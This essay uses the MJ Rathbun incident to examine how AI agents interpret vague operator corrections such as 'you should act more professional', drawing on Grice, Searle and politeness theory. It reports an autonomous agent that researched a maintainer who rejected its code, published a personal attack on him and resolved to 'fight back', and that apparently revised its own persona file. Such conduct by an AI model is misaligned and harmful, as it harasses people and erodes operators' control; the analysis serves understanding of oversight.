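# How AI agents should interpret vague corrective feedback from operators

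## What a vague correction leaves open: the case of MJ Rathbun

An AI agent is a system built around a language model that uses tools to act over many steps, often with little supervision. It can run commands, edit files, send messages or publish a web page, and after each result it goes on to its next action without waiting for a person. The operator is the person or organisation that sets up and directs the agent. Operators give directions in ordinary language, and when an agent does something they dislike, they often respond with a vague correction, a short message such as "be more careful" or "tone it down" that tells the agent to behave differently without saying exactly how.

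The operator making the remark usually has an intended constraint in mind, which is a limit they want to put on the agent's behaviour. The agent has to infer that constraint from a few words and whatever context it has. People make this kind of inference constantly, and linguists use the term implicature for what a speaker means beyond the words and expects the hearer to work out. An agent that infers the wrong constraint may act on it many times before anyone checks.

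Much of what an agent works from is text written earlier. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before any particular request. Some operators keep part of it in a persona file, which describes the temperament, opinions and manners the agent should have. Agents also write memory notes to read in later sessions. A language model carries nothing over between sessions by itself, so a correction lasts beyond the conversation only if it is saved in a file.

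In February 2026, an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun published an attack on a programmer who had rejected its code. Its operator later published the one correction they remembered giving it, along with the persona file and samples of their other messages, which is more context than is available for most corrections of agents.

### The refused contribution and the attack

MJ Rathbun was an autonomous agent running on OpenClaw, agent software that was then only weeks old. It worked on GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source software. Anyone may propose a change to an open-source project by opening a pull request, and the project's maintainers, many of them volunteers, decide whether to accept it. The operator wanted the agent to find bugs in scientific projects, fix them and open pull requests, according to a statement quoted at length in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me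 – The Operator Came Forward* (Shambaugh, 2026). Scott Shambaugh is the programmer the agent attacked, and his blog posts are the fullest account of the affair.

The agent's contribution was to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. An open issue suggested replacing one function for joining arrays of numbers with faster alternatives. In *First Open Source Contribution*, Rathbun (2026) described starting with a script that swapped all 52 uses of the function across 20 files. Automated tests failed almost immediately because the replacement breaks when one array has two dimensions and the other has one. The agent then sorted the uses into three cases and reduced the change to nine replacements in four files, which passed the tests. It wrote that small, safe changes are better than fixing everything at once.

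That episode contrasts with what came later. A failing test is about as specific as feedback can get. It points to a particular line and mismatch, and when it passes, the programmer knows that this fault is gone. The agent did well with that kind of feedback.

Shambaugh then closed the pull request, writing that the issue was for human contributors. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me – More Things Have Happened* gives his full reasons. Matplotlib requires a human in the loop for new code, to spare its volunteers' time. The project had also set the issue aside to give beginners a way in, and he had spent longer writing it up than the fix would have taken. The maintainers later decided that the speed gain was too fragile and dependent on the machine to be worth having, so they would not have merged the code anyway.

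The agent recorded what it did next in *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), a post in the style of a work log that includes the heading "Counterattack". It looked through Shambaugh's history and found at least seven accepted performance improvements. It compared one of these, a 25% speedup, with its own 36% speedup and called the difference hypocrisy. It then published a blog post that it described as "scathing" and linked to it in a comment on the closed pull request. In the comment, which Willison (2026) reproduced in *12th February 2026*, the agent told Shambaugh to "Judge the code, not the coder" and accused him of prejudice. The lessons in the log included "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back". The next steps included watching whether Shambaugh would respond or double down, and documenting future incidents to build a case for the rights of AI contributors.

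The post had some effect. About a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw sided with the agent, mostly where people had followed a link straight to its blog.

### The correction and the instructions around it

According to the operator, the agent then messaged them about the negative feedback it was getting on the pull request. The operator says they replied "you should act more professional", and adds, "That was it."

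The reply was typical of how the operator managed the agent. They described their part as "five to ten word replies with min supervision". They had told the agent to schedule its own reminders for nearly everything, from checking mentions to answering issues. It was also to blog frequently about its work and document its dealings on GitHub, so that they could read the blog instead of answering messages. When the agent reported a comment or a mention, the operator usually replied "you respond, dont ask me" or "respond how you want".

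These habits bear on the correction in two ways. First, the agent had standing orders to blog about its work and its engagement on GitHub, and the post about Shambaugh was that kind of post. "You should act more professional" does not withdraw those orders. Second, the operator had already discouraged questions, so an agent unsure of what the correction meant had good reason to expect that asking would be unwelcome.

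The persona file influenced the agent in the same direction. OpenClaw calls this file SOUL.md, and the version the operator released opens by describing the agent as a "scientific programming God". "Be resourceful" instructs the agent to work things out from files and documentation first, and to ask only if stuck. "Don't stand down" instructs it to hold its ground when it is right and not to let humans or AI intimidate it. "Call things out" favours charm over cruelty but rules out sugarcoating. One line encourages swearing where it fits and disparages "sterile corporate praise", and another supports free speech. A section headed "The Only Real Rule" forbids being an asshole and leaking private information, and allows everything else.

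Given the contents of that file, the operator could have meant several things by "professional". They may have been objecting to the swearing and bluntness, which contrast most readily with the word. They may have meant to suspend "Don't stand down", or to leave that line in force and change only how the agent fights, in which case a calm, polished, well-sourced attack on the next maintainer would satisfy both instructions. They may also have been reminding the agent that it had broken the only real rule. The mild wording fits that last reading a little poorly, though an operator who writes everything in five to ten words may not weigh their wording much.

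It is also unclear who wrote the file. OpenClaw's default persona file includes an invitation for the agent to revise it, and this file kept that invitation. Shambaugh noticed that some lines contain spelling mistakes and sound like a person, while others match the style of AI-written text. The operator did not know when "Don't stand down" or the free-speech line had been added or changed. So the agent may have written part of the text it later used to interpret its operator's correction. If the operator did not have "Don't stand down" in mind, they can hardly have meant the correction as an exception to it. A person correcting a colleague can usually assume that both of them remember the same earlier instructions. Here that assumption may have been wrong without either the operator or the agent being able to tell.

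### The apology, and the post that stayed up

Willison noted the agent's apology post in his entry for 12 February, and Tom's Hardware's *Rogue OpenClaw AI wrote and published 'hit piece' on a Python developer* also reported that the agent had backtracked. This evidence does not show that the correction led to the apology.

Shambaugh's third post, archived in the AI Incident Database as *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), uses the agent's GitHub activity to show that it worked in one continuous block of 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The attack came eight hours in. The apology came within the same block, so it followed the attack by at most 51 hours. *Two Hours of War*, written soon after the attack, expresses no regret and mentions no message from the operator. The operator said they sent their message after the agent's comment linking to the attack, but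 gave no date or time.

In a comment on its own website's code repository, the agent wrote that, after the matplotlib incident, it had received guidance to "work out issues with maintainers" and "not waste tokens arguing" (tokens are the units of text by which model use is billed). This matches the operator's account on the main point, that the correction followed the attack and so cannot have caused it. The comment does not show whether the correction came before the apology and may have prompted it, or came after the agent had already apologised.

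Shambaugh had also answered the agent publicly on the pull request, at length and in specific terms, and the apology could easily have been a response to him. Willison's phrase, that the agent "responded with an apology post", reads that way, although he wrote it before anyone outside knew that the operator had sent a correction.

The operator recalled a single remark about being professional, but the agent's comment reported two different pieces of advice. The operator may have forgotten some messages, or the agent may have been paraphrasing. If it was paraphrasing, it changed the point from professionalism to efficiency by saying that arguing wastes tokens. Shambaugh thought the comment was confused and advised against relying on it, with good reason, since in the same passage the agent appears to name itself as its own deployer.

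The attack post stayed online after the apology, which Shambaugh took as a sign that no operator was paying attention. The agent had the means to remove things. It published its own blog from the command line, and in its log of the attack it recorded deleting its first comment to Shambaugh because the link to the post was broken, then commenting again with a working link.

The agent also went on submitting code to other projects and blogging about the experience in the days that followed. The operator left it running for six days after the attack and didn't explain why. Shambaugh recorded no further attacks. The correction may have worked, but public criticism, the extra guidance the agent mentioned, or a few days in which nobody provoked it similarly would explain that equally well.

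### How far to trust the account

The evidence for the wording of the correction is thin. It comes entirely from a statement by the anonymous operator, who has an interest in looking blameless. One line of the statement, "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", also contradicts the sentences on either side of it, though the operator almost certainly left out a "not".

Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack on its own, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that there was no agent, only a person posing as one.

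He cited the speed and volume of the output, its factual errors, and a prose style quite unlike the operator's as evidence of autonomous action. The persona file the operator released also matched one the agent had posted separately, apart from some missing lines at the end. Within the 75%, he left open whether the operator had written a combative persona or the agent had drifted into one by editing its own file. He also gave reasons to doubt that the agent acted autonomously. The operator could have made up the whole statement, no logs exist beyond the GitHub activity, and the operator could have messaged the agent at any time during the 59 hours. The 5% rests partly on a Tsinghua University estimate that humans posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

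These odds are one man's estimate, and he was the target, but he gave evidence against his favoured explanation as well as for it. He thought the exact scenario did not matter for his purposes, because personalised harassment had become easy to produce either way. It matters much more for the study of corrections. If the operator approved the attack, then either the operator never sent "you should act more professional" or the message meant something closer to "do that with more polish". If a person was playing the agent, no language model read the correction at all.

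Even if the most likely account is right, nobody can say which model read the correction. The operator switched between several models from several companies so that no one company could see everything the agent was doing. One model may have written the attack, another may have received the correction and a third may have written the apology. The case is therefore poor evidence of how well any particular model understands vague corrections, and a single case could not show how often such corrections go wrong. It is still useful because "you should act more professional" leaves the same things unspecified regardless of who sent it or what read it, and the published instructions let an outsider see how little the context clarified them.

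### The five unknowns

A vague correction can leave five things open: the fault, its severity, the new standard, the remedy and the scope. Shambaugh's public answer to the agent helps illustrate them because it was a specific correction of the same agent over the same events.

The correction left open which act had prompted it. The agent had done many things that someone might call unprofessional. It had taken on an issue meant for beginners, apparently without checking the project's policy. It had searched a stranger's work for material to use against him, attributed his decision to ego and insecurity, published the accusation, and posted the link where his colleagues would see it. The operator was replying to reports of negative feedback on the pull request, which might suggest that the problem was the comment there rather than the blog post. They had not reviewed the post before it went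 up, and it is unclear from their statement whether they had read it by the time they sent the correction. An operator who has seen only the complaints may have no particular act in mind, in which case even a skilled agent cannot work out which one they meant. Shambaugh, by contrast, named the act: publishing a blog post that accused a maintainer of prejudice because he had closed a pull request.

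The correction also leaves open how serious the fault was. "More professional" would suit an email with too many exclamation marks, but here it followed a public attack on a named person. Shambaugh told the agent that personal attacks like these would normally lead to an immediate ban. An agent that thinks the fault is slight will adjust its next comment and carry on working, while one that thinks it is grave has reason to stop, tell its operator what happened and deal with the damage first. The operator's wording fits either reading and is weak evidence of severity, because someone who is habitually brief will be brief even about a disaster.

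The correction also leaves open what standard the agent should now meet, because professional conduct differs from one profession to another. A customer-service worker would have thanked Shambaugh for his time, while a newspaper columnist can publish a harsh piece about a named person and remain professional if the facts are right. The operator presumably had a software contributor in mind, and the persona file gives that guess some support by describing the agent as a scientific programming god. But contributors often argue with maintainers, so even if the guess is right, the agent still doesn't know how hard it may push. Shambaugh said a contributor who disagrees with a decision should first leave a comment asking for an explanation, which is a standard anyone could check.

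"You should act more professional" covers future conduct but doesn't specify a remedy for what the agent has already done. An agent could obey it from that moment on and still leave every earlier post in place. The operator might have wanted the attack taken down, corrected, apologised for or simply dropped. Shambaugh's answer was no clearer, since he did not ask for the post to come down. He later asked GitHub to preserve the agent's account as a public record of the event, so deletion, which looks like the obvious repair, might have removed something he wanted kept. A retraction at the top of the post would have served him better than silence or deletion, but an agent would have had trouble working that out from the operator's five words, and would have had to guess even from Shambaugh's much longer message.

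Finally, the scope of the correction is the set of situations it covers and how long it applies. The operator might have meant this thread, matplotlib, every maintainer, or everything the agent publishes. They might also have meant private messages, where the persona file encouraged swearing. Shambaugh took a broad view, saying that such a response was inappropriate "in any context", with or without a written policy. The operator did not say how long the correction should last, which mattered because the agent started each session fresh from its files. The correction would last only if it was written into one of them. The agent had permission to edit its own persona file, so it may well have chosen the wording itself and decided whether to keep "Don't stand down" alongside it.

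Resolving one of these unknowns may not resolve the others. An agent that knew the blog post was the fault would still not know whether to take it down, and one that knew the offence was serious could still apply the lesson only to matplotlib. An agent that reads the correction too narrowly could treat the next maintainer the same way. If it reads the correction too broadly, it will drop every disagreement, even when the reviewer is wrong about the code, although the operator ran it to find mistakes in code.

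## How hearers work out an unstated request

People leave the same things open when they correct each other, and they usually understand each other anyway. A manager who says "you should act more professional" after a meeting expects a junior colleague to know which part of the meeting was the problem and roughly what to do about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* points out that most such inferences go unnoticed. When someone asks "Could you close the door?", the hearer usually closes it without answering "Yes".

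Since the 1960s, philosophers of language have tried to write out the reasoning that would take a hearer from the words to the unstated request. Applying this reasoning to the operator's remark to MJ Rathbun shows how many of the five unknowns it settles.

### Cooperation and the four maxims

*Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975) begins with two people discussing a friend who works in a bank. One asks how the friend is getting on, and the other answers that he likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. Taken literally, the remark about prison means only that he hasn't been there, but the hearer will suspect something more, perhaps that the friend is the sort of person to give in to temptation. Grice introduced the word "implicature" for this extra meaning.

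Grice's explanation rests on a cooperative principle. Talk usually has some purpose or direction that both parties accept, and each expects the other to contribute what that purpose requires at that point. Four groups of maxims describe what this involves. Under Quantity, speakers should give as much information as the exchange needs and no more. Under Quality, they should avoid saying what they believe to be false or lack good evidence for. Relation has a single maxim, "Be relevant", which Grice admitted conceals a number of problems. Manner covers how speakers say things, which should be clear, unambiguous, brief and orderly.

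"Cooperative" is a technical term here. Davies (2000) stresses that Grice claimed talk follows a pattern that lets a hearer calculate the implied meaning from the conventional one, not that people are cooperative in the dictionary sense. An operator can be curt, impatient and unhelpful and still be cooperative in Grice's sense.

Grice worded the maxims as though people talked only to exchange information, but he said they would need broadening to cover talk that directs other people's actions, such as corrections. He also thought the maxims had counterparts outside talk. For example, someone mending a car who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six. Similarly, an operator who gives five words of feedback when the agent needs forty has supplied too little, and the agent has to work out why.

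Hearers learn most from apparent breaches of the maxims, and in two of Grice's examples the speaker says too little. In one, a teacher writes a reference for a student applying for a philosophy job and mentions only his excellent English and regular attendance. The teacher must know more and must realize the reader wants it, so the reader concludes that the teacher is reluctant to write that the student is no good at philosophy. In the other, someone planning a holiday asks where a friend lives and gets the answer "Somewhere in the South of France." The speaker knows this is too vague to be useful, so the hearer concludes that the speaker doesn't know the town and would have to guess to be more exact. Saying too little leads hearers to different conclusions, depending on what they already believe about the speaker.

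Grice's definition has three parts. A speaker who says one thing, p, implicates another, q, if:

1. the hearer may presume that the speaker is following the maxims, or at least the cooperative principle;
2. the hearer has to suppose that the speaker thinks q in order to square the saying of p with that presumption;
3. the speaker thinks the hearer is able to work this out.

The hearer works out an unstated request from the conventional meaning of the words, what they refer to, the maxims, the context and background knowledge. The hearer also assumes that both parties have all of this available and know or assume that they do. That assumption is doubtful in the case of MJ Rathbun, whose operator may not have known what the persona file said by then.

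The definition comes with two tests. A hearer must be able to support the implicature with an argument, even if they grasped it intuitively, and a speaker must be able to cancel it. Grice stated the second test for implicatures that a form of words normally carries. For example, "He is meeting a woman this evening" normally suggests that she isn't his wife, but a speaker can add "his wife, as it happens" without contradiction. Being able to cancel a suggestion shows that it isn't part of what the words mean, but doesn't prove that the speaker intended it on a given occasion, because a speaker can just as easily disown something they never meant.

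### From a statement to a request

Grice's examples are mostly statements that convey further statements. Searle's *Indirect speech acts* (1979) deals with requests, focusing on cases where a speaker means the literal sentence and also something more. "I want you to do it" states the speaker's wishes, but people use it mainly to ask for the thing. This is an indirect request, meaning a request made with a sentence that literally does something else.

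Searle had already argued that a request must meet certain conditions, and he noticed that people often make requests by mentioning one of them. Someone who says "Can you pass the salt?" is asking about the hearer's ability, which is one of the conditions for requesting the salt. The table applies his four conditions to that example and to the operator's remark.

| Condition on a request | "Can you pass the salt?" | "You should act more professional" |
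|---|---|---|
| Preparatory: the hearer is able to do the act | The hearer can reach the salt | The agent can change how it writes, and can edit or delete its posts |
| Sincerity: the speaker wants the hearer to do it | The speaker wants the salt | The operator wants some change |
| Propositional content: the speaker predicates a future act of the hearer | Passing the salt | Behaving more professionally, which many different acts would satisfy |
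| Essential: the utterance counts as an attempt to get the hearer to do it | An attempt to get the salt | An attempt to get the agent to behave differently |

A speaker can also make an indirect request by stating a reason for doing the act. Searle's examples include "You should leave immediately," and "you should act more professional" has the same form. So the agent can tell without much difficulty that the operator is asking for something.

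The propositional content is harder to work out, because the salt question names the act while the operator's remark gives only a description that the act must fit. The condition requires only a future act, and both taking down last night's post and writing a politer comment tomorrow meet it.

Searle wrote out a full derivation for a different case. One person proposes going to the movies, and the other replies, "I have to study for an exam." The hearer assumes the reply is relevant. A relevant reply to a proposal would accept it, refuse it, offer an alternative or discuss it further, and a statement about studying does none of these literally. So the speaker probably means more than the literal statement. Studying for an exam and seeing a film each take up much of an evening, so the speaker probably can't do both. A person can't sincerely agree to do something they are unable to do, so the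 reply is probably a refusal.

The hearer in that derivation first establishes that the remark has a further meaning, and then works out what it is, mostly from the fact that an evening has only so many hours. The agent can easily tell that the operator's remark has a further meaning, but will have a much harder time finding a fact that shows what that meaning is.

An indirect request can also carry more than one unstated meaning. Clark (1979), in *Responding to Indirect Speech Acts*, gives the example of a parent who asks, "Haven't you forgotten to clean your room?" Through this question, the parent asserts that the child has forgotten, conveys a wish to have the room clean and requests that the child clean it now. Separately from that request, the parent also scolds the child for not having cleaned it before. The operator's remark could likewise be both a request about future behaviour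 and a reprimand for past behaviour.

Clark also studied how people reply to indirect requests, in five experiments in which researchers telephoned 950 local merchants to ask for ordinary information. He argued that speakers sometimes mean the literal question or statement seriously and sometimes only as a matter of form. A cooperative hearer may skip a literal meaning that is only a form, but has to respond to the request itself. "Yes, I can" is a poor answer to "Can you tell me what time it is?" because it leaves out the time. By the same rule, an agent that replied "You're right, that was unprofessional" and changed nothing would have answered the operator's statement and ignored the request.

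Sperber and Wilson gave a rival account in *Relevance* (1986). They replaced the maxims with a single idea: an utterance is more relevant the more it changes what the hearer believes or can conclude, and less relevant the more effort it takes to process. A speaker who claims someone's attention implies that the utterance is worth the effort. The hearer tries interpretations in the order they come to mind and stops at the first that is relevant enough. Grice's account has no such stopping rule, and the rule suggests one way a correction can go wrong. An agent whose persona file encourages swearing will readily think of the contrast between swearing and professionalism. It might try "stop swearing" first, find that this makes sense of the remark and look no further. But the operator had just heard about angry replies on a pull request and was more likely thinking of that quarrel. Relevance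 theory can describe this mismatch well, but a hearer who doesn't know what the speaker was thinking of can't use the theory to tell that they have stopped too early.

### The meaning of "more professional"

The grammar of a sentence often leaves open what the speaker is doing with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the example "You'll be more punctual", which could be a prediction, a command or a threat. The word "should" makes the operator's sentence clearer in that respect. The sentence makes a comparison, which requires less than it appears to.

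Combined with "should", "more" means that the operator requires a higher degree of professionalism than the agent has been showing. The remark is therefore a criticism, even though no word in it names a fault. The operator didn't say how much more professional the agent should be. Nor does the remark imply that the agent's present behaviour is unprofessional, since someone who should be fitter for a mountain expedition may already be quite fit. The operator also didn't specify which past conduct the agent should compare its future conduct with, which could be one comment, the whole dispute or everything it had published so far.

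"Professional" is harder still to interpret because it covers at least tone, conduct towards other people, competence and discretion, and the importance of each varies with the job.

Some invented scores show how much the weights matter. Suppose an agent scores 3 out of 10 for tone, 1 for conduct, 8 for competence and 2 for discretion. With equal weights its average is 3.5, and raising either tone or conduct by six points brings it to 5. If the operator cares mostly about conduct, and gives it 70% of the weight and the others 10% each, the average starts at 2.0. Raising tone by six points then brings it only to 2.6, while raising conduct by six points brings it to 6.2. An agent that assumes equal weights would see no reason to prefer one improvement to the other, and could pick tone, which its operator would hardly notice.

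An average may not be the right model. A strong heart doesn't make someone with failing kidneys healthy. "Professional" seems to work the same way when the failing is serious, since nobody would call a surgeon who operated drunk professional, however courteous the surgeon was. But "healthier" and "more professional" require less. A patient whose heart recovers is healthier, even if the kidneys still fail. Likewise, an agent that cleans up its language but keeps attacking people has become more professional in one respect, and could claim to have done what the operator asked.

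The operator's use of "act" is weak evidence that the complaint is about conduct, since "sound" would have been just as brief if the complaint were only about tone. But people also use "act" with an adjective to mean putting on an appearance, as in "act natural", and someone typing a five-word reply probably didn't choose the verb with much care.

### The operator's remark, step by step

The derivation below assumes, as the operator says, that the agent reported negative feedback on its pull request and that the operator replied with this one sentence.

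1. **The literal act.** The operator has stated that the agent's behaviour ought to be more professional than it has been.

2. **Why just then.** The remark followed the agent's report. As a general observation about good conduct it would have been a strange thing to send at that moment, so the agent should assume that it concerns the feedback. It was also a departure from habit. The operator usually told the agent to respond however it liked, and this time commented on how it behaved.

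3. **The request.** The sentence gives a reason for acting differently, which is a standard way to make a request. Nothing suggests that the operator was merely sharing an opinion. The agent can therefore conclude that the operator wants a change, and that the remark is also a reprimand.

4. **The event.** The complaints concerned the pull request, where the agent had accused a maintainer of prejudice and linked to its post attacking him. "Professional" would be an odd word for slow or broken code, so the technical work is probably not the issue. The comment is the most likely target, and the post comes in with it because the comment existed to send people there.

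5. **Why nothing more specific.** There are at least four possible explanations. The operator may have thought the fault too obvious to name. They may have been reluctant to spell it out, like the teacher writing the reference. They may have known too little to be specific, like the speaker with a friend in the South of France, because they had seen the complaints and not the post. Or they may simply have written five words because they always did.

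6. **What remains.** The agent can rule out the idea that the operator wanted better code, or wanted nothing to change. Three readings remain: soften the tone, stop attacking people, or stop attacking people and also withdraw the post.

The fifth step helps less than one would hope. If the operator thought the fault was obvious, the agent should pick the most conspicuous one, which was surely the public attack. If the operator had not read the post, they may have had no particular act in mind. Reluctance to name the fault seems the least likely explanation, since people usually hold back to spare someone's feelings or avoid a quarrel, and this operator had little reason to do either with a program. The operator also normally wrote little, so the agent can't infer anything from the missing detail. A reader can draw a conclusion from the teacher's short reference only because teachers normally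 write more.

The same problem arises when the agent judges how serious the criticism is. Grice's example of understatement is saying that a man who has broken up all the furniture "was a little intoxicated". The hearer knows about the furniture, sees that the description is far too mild and takes the speaker to mean something much stronger. "You should act more professional" would work the same way if the operator had read the attack and expected the agent to notice how mild the remark was. If the operator had seen only a few irritated comments, they meant it as mild criticism of what looked like a minor problem.

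Of the three remaining readings, "Stop attacking people" best captures what the agent should do next. Clark argued that hearers understand indirect requests partly by recognising the speaker's goals and plans, and an operator who responds to a report of complaints presumably wants fewer complaints. Softening the tone would do little to reduce them, because politely accusing a volunteer of prejudice would have angered much the same people. The main evidence against this reading is the persona file's instruction not to back down, but the agent could follow that instruction by arguing about the code without discussing the maintainer's character.

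### What the context would have to settle

"You should act more professional" doesn't establish whether the operator wants the post withdrawn. The agent can check this by adding each option to the sentence. The operator could add "and take the post down" without being repetitive, or "but leave the post up" without contradiction, so either addition would tell the agent something new.

Grice's maxims don't settle whether the operator wanted the post withdrawn either. Under his definition, a speaker implicates q only if the hearer has to suppose q to make sense of what the speaker said. The agent has to suppose that the operator wanted some change in how it treated people, because the reply would otherwise have been pointless. But the reply makes sense without supposing that the operator also wanted the post withdrawn. The operator may well have wanted that, but then they intended a constraint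 they hadn't implicated, and an agent could interpret the remark flawlessly without finding it.

Grice held that when several explanations would each make sense of a remark, the implicature is the whole set of them joined by "or", and that if the list is open-ended, the implicature is indeterminate too. This is a sensible description of how people talk, and in conversation the vagueness may do no harm because the hearer can wait and see. It is more of a problem for an agent about to run a command, which will either leave the post up or take it down.

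A small change in the agent's preceding message would settle the question. If the agent had asked, "The maintainer's colleagues want the post removed. Should I leave it up?", the reply "you should act more professional" would pretty clearly mean no. If it had asked, "Should I delete the post and pretend it never happened?", the same reply would count against a quiet deletion and in favour of a correction or an apology that readers could see. If it had asked whether to publish a second post about the maintainer, the reply would mean no, but would leave open what to do about the first.

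Without a question like that, the agent would need other facts, most importantly whether the operator had read the post. An operator who knew it was online and still drawing criticism, but didn't mention it, might have been content to leave it there or thought removal too obvious to mention. If the operator had never opened the post, their silence wouldn't indicate either, because nobody can deliberately leave out something they don't know about. The agent would also benefit from knowing how this operator had handled earlier mistakes. If they had always asked for a deletion when they wanted one, their silence would suggest they didn't want one here. The wishes of the person attacked matter too, but the agent would have to learn those from him, not from the operator's remark.

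### The objection that the reasoning comes afterwards

People don't seem to do anything this elaborate when a colleague tells them off. A reviewer pressed this point in *Expression and Meaning*, the London Review of Books' review of the 1979 collection that reprinted Searle's essay. Searle had conceded that people don't consciously make such derivations in ordinary conversation, and that a hearer can simply hear "Can you pass the salt?" as a request. The reviewer asked how an inference that nobody consciously makes could explain that experience. Searle's derivations also conclude only that the utterance is probably a request, whereas the hearer seems to know that it is one. The reviewer still thought there must be something right in Searle's treatment.

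Other linguists have tried to explain the most familiar forms without inference. Ruytenbeek, in *Indirect Speech Acts*, describes Jerrold Sadock's proposal that "Can you close the window?" is ambiguous, with one meaning that asks about ability and another that requests the action. The hearer then picks a meaning instead of reasoning from one to the other. Ruytenbeek doubts that this solution extends much beyond "can" and "will". It couldn't cover "It's cold in here", which people use to get a window closed even though it contains no word for closing or for windows.

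Grice has a better reply, because he didn't require hearers to go through the steps. A hearer may grasp an implicature by intuition, so long as an argument could replace the intuition. The derivation serves as a justification, just as a written proof can justify a result that a mathematician first reached by intuition. It lets someone else check whether the hearer was entitled to the conclusion. It doesn't describe the hearer's actual thinking, so we still need psychology to answer the reviewer's question about how people hear requests.

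One problem with this reply is that if the argument can come afterwards, a hearer may be able to construct one for whatever they had already decided. An agent that wanted to carry on its dispute could reason that the operator had told it to stand its ground and had never withdrawn that instruction, so the operator must have wanted the same dispute in better prose. An agent inclined to drop the matter could reason that the operator was responding to complaints and that any further argument would bring more of them, so it should stop arguing altogether. Both arguments have true premises and follow Grice's pattern, but their conclusions are incompatible.

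Both arguments explain the operator's remark, but they fail because the hearer doesn't *have to* suppose their conclusions to make sense of it. The hearer does have to suppose that the operator wanted some change in how the agent treated people. To check an interpretation of a correction, then, a hearer should look for a rival that explains the remark equally well. If there is one, the interpretation is only something the speaker might have meant, and the hearer needs more evidence before treating it as an instruction.

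## Why people soften criticism, and how often it is misread

MJ Rathbun's operator may have left the fault unnamed out of tact or brevity. If the operator was being tactful, the mild phrase may describe a grave fault, so the agent should suspect that "more professional" is an understatement. If the operator was only being brief, they would have sent much the same phrase whatever had happened, so the agent can learn little from its mildness about how serious the fault was.

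Linguists have a detailed theory of how people speak tactfully, but they developed it for conversations between people, and its central assumption is doubtful when the listener is a program.

### Face and the weight of a threat

In the 1950s the sociologist Erving Goffman used the word "face" for the image of themselves that people claim in conversation and rely on each other to keep up. Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson based a theory of politeness on this idea in their 1987 book *Politeness*. They distinguished positive face, the wish to have one's self-image appreciated and approved of, from negative face, the wish to act freely without others imposing.

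Criticism threatens the hearer's positive face, the wish to be approved of. A request threatens negative face, because a hearer who accepts it is no longer free to do something else. A correction threatens both. Soubki, Choi and Rambow (2024), in *Examining Gender and Power on Wikipedia Through Face and Politeness*, stress that the threat comes from what the speaker is trying to do, not from the wording. In one of their examples, a Wikipedia editor asks another why they requested a second review three days after the first one failed. In another, an editor asks why a category has an unusual name. Both questions oblige the hearer to answer, but only the first challenges what the hearer did. Gentler wording would soften that challenge but not remove it.

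Brown and Levinson ranked the ways of making such a threat from bluntest to most cautious. In these invented examples, an operator wants an agent to remove a post.

| Strategy | What the speaker does about the hearer's face | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bald, on record | Nothing | "Take the post down." |
| Positive politeness | Shows approval or fellowship | "Your fixes are great. Let's take the post down so people notice them." |
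| Negative politeness | Plays down the imposition | "Sorry to ask, but could you possibly take the post down?" |
| Off record | Hints, and leaves the hearer to draw the conclusion | "That post is getting a lot of attention." |
| Silence | Avoids the threat | No message |

The choice depends on the weight of the threat, which Brown and Levinson treated as a sum:

W = D + P + R

D is the social distance between the two people, P is the hearer's power over the speaker, and R is how big an imposition their culture considers the act. The greater the weight, the further down the table the speaker will go.

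Suppose each factor runs from 1 to 7, and a junior programmer wants the head of another department to withdraw a public post. The distance might be 4, the power 6 and the imposition 5, for a total weight of 15. If the head of department wants the same thing from the junior programmer, the distance and imposition stay the same, but the power drops to 1 and the weight to 10. The theory predicts that the head of department will be blunter than the junior programmer, but not how blunt either will be, because it doesn't specify the weight at which people switch from one strategy to the next.

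"You should act more professional" is hard to place in the table. It is bald in that its disapproval is open and it contains no praise, apology or hedge. But it is also vague about what the agent should do, and Brown and Levinson counted vagueness as a way of going off record. They assumed that speakers become less clear as they become gentler. This operator was unclear without being especially gentle, which suggests that tact can't be the whole explanation for the vagueness.

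### Hints that a speaker can deny

In Brown and Levinson's theory, speakers cooperate to protect each other's face. Pinker, Nowak and Lee objected in *The logic of indirect speech* (2008) that most relationships mix cooperation with conflict, and that people often hint because an open statement could be used against them.

Their main example is a driver stopped for running a red light who would like to offer a bribe but doesn't know whether the police officer is corrupt. Suppose, using invented amounts, that a ticket costs $200, a bribe $50 and an arrest for bribery $5,000, and that half of all officers are honest. A driver who says nothing pays $200. A driver who openly offers money pays $50 half the time and $5,000 the other half, an average of $2,525. A driver who says "maybe the best thing would be to take care of it here" pays $50 if the officer is corrupt. An honest officer may see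 what the driver means but can't prove it, and writes the ticket. The average is then $125, the lowest of the three.

Hinting at a bribe helps the driver only because a corrupt officer will act on a vaguer remark than an honest officer could take to court. Pinker and colleagues show that if both kinds of officer responded to directness in the same way, with the chance of a reaction rising in a straight line, the driver should either say nothing or offer the bribe openly.

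People also hint where no law is involved, for instance when a diner tries to bribe a head waiter for a table. Pinker and colleagues attribute this to the awkwardness of treating someone as a trading partner when they expected deference or friendship. A third part of their theory explains why people use hints that fool nobody. If Harry invites Sally up to see his etchings and she declines, both know what he was asking. But Sally may wonder whether Harry thinks she missed it, and Harry may wonder whether she thinks he missed her refusal. This uncertainty lets them go on as friends. If he had asked openly, both would know that both knew, and neither could pretend otherwise.

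*The alignment model of indirect communication* (Achimova, Franke and Butz, 2025) describes a more everyday case. A speaker is thrilled by an election result but unsure of the listener's politics, so they call it "interesting". They can then still hide their enthusiasm if the listener turns out to be dismayed.

An operator has no reason to keep a correction deniable from the agent, which can't arrest them or end a friendship. But other people may read the messages later, as they did in this case. "You should act more professional" reads well in a public statement because it shows disapproval without showing that the operator knew about the attack and left it online. An order to delete the post would have been easier to enforce, because an agent that left it up would plainly have disobeyed, but it would also have shown that the operator knew. There is no evidence that the operator considered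 any of this. The reply was in their usual five-word style, so they more likely typed it without much thought.

### Whether operators have any reason to be tactful

Brown and Levinson's theory predicts that an operator will correct an agent bluntly. The agent has no authority over the operator, so the power term in their formula (P) is as low as it can be. Rewriting a comment or removing a post takes the agent almost no effort, so the imposition term (R) is small too. And if the agent has no self-image to protect, nothing the operator writes can threaten its face.

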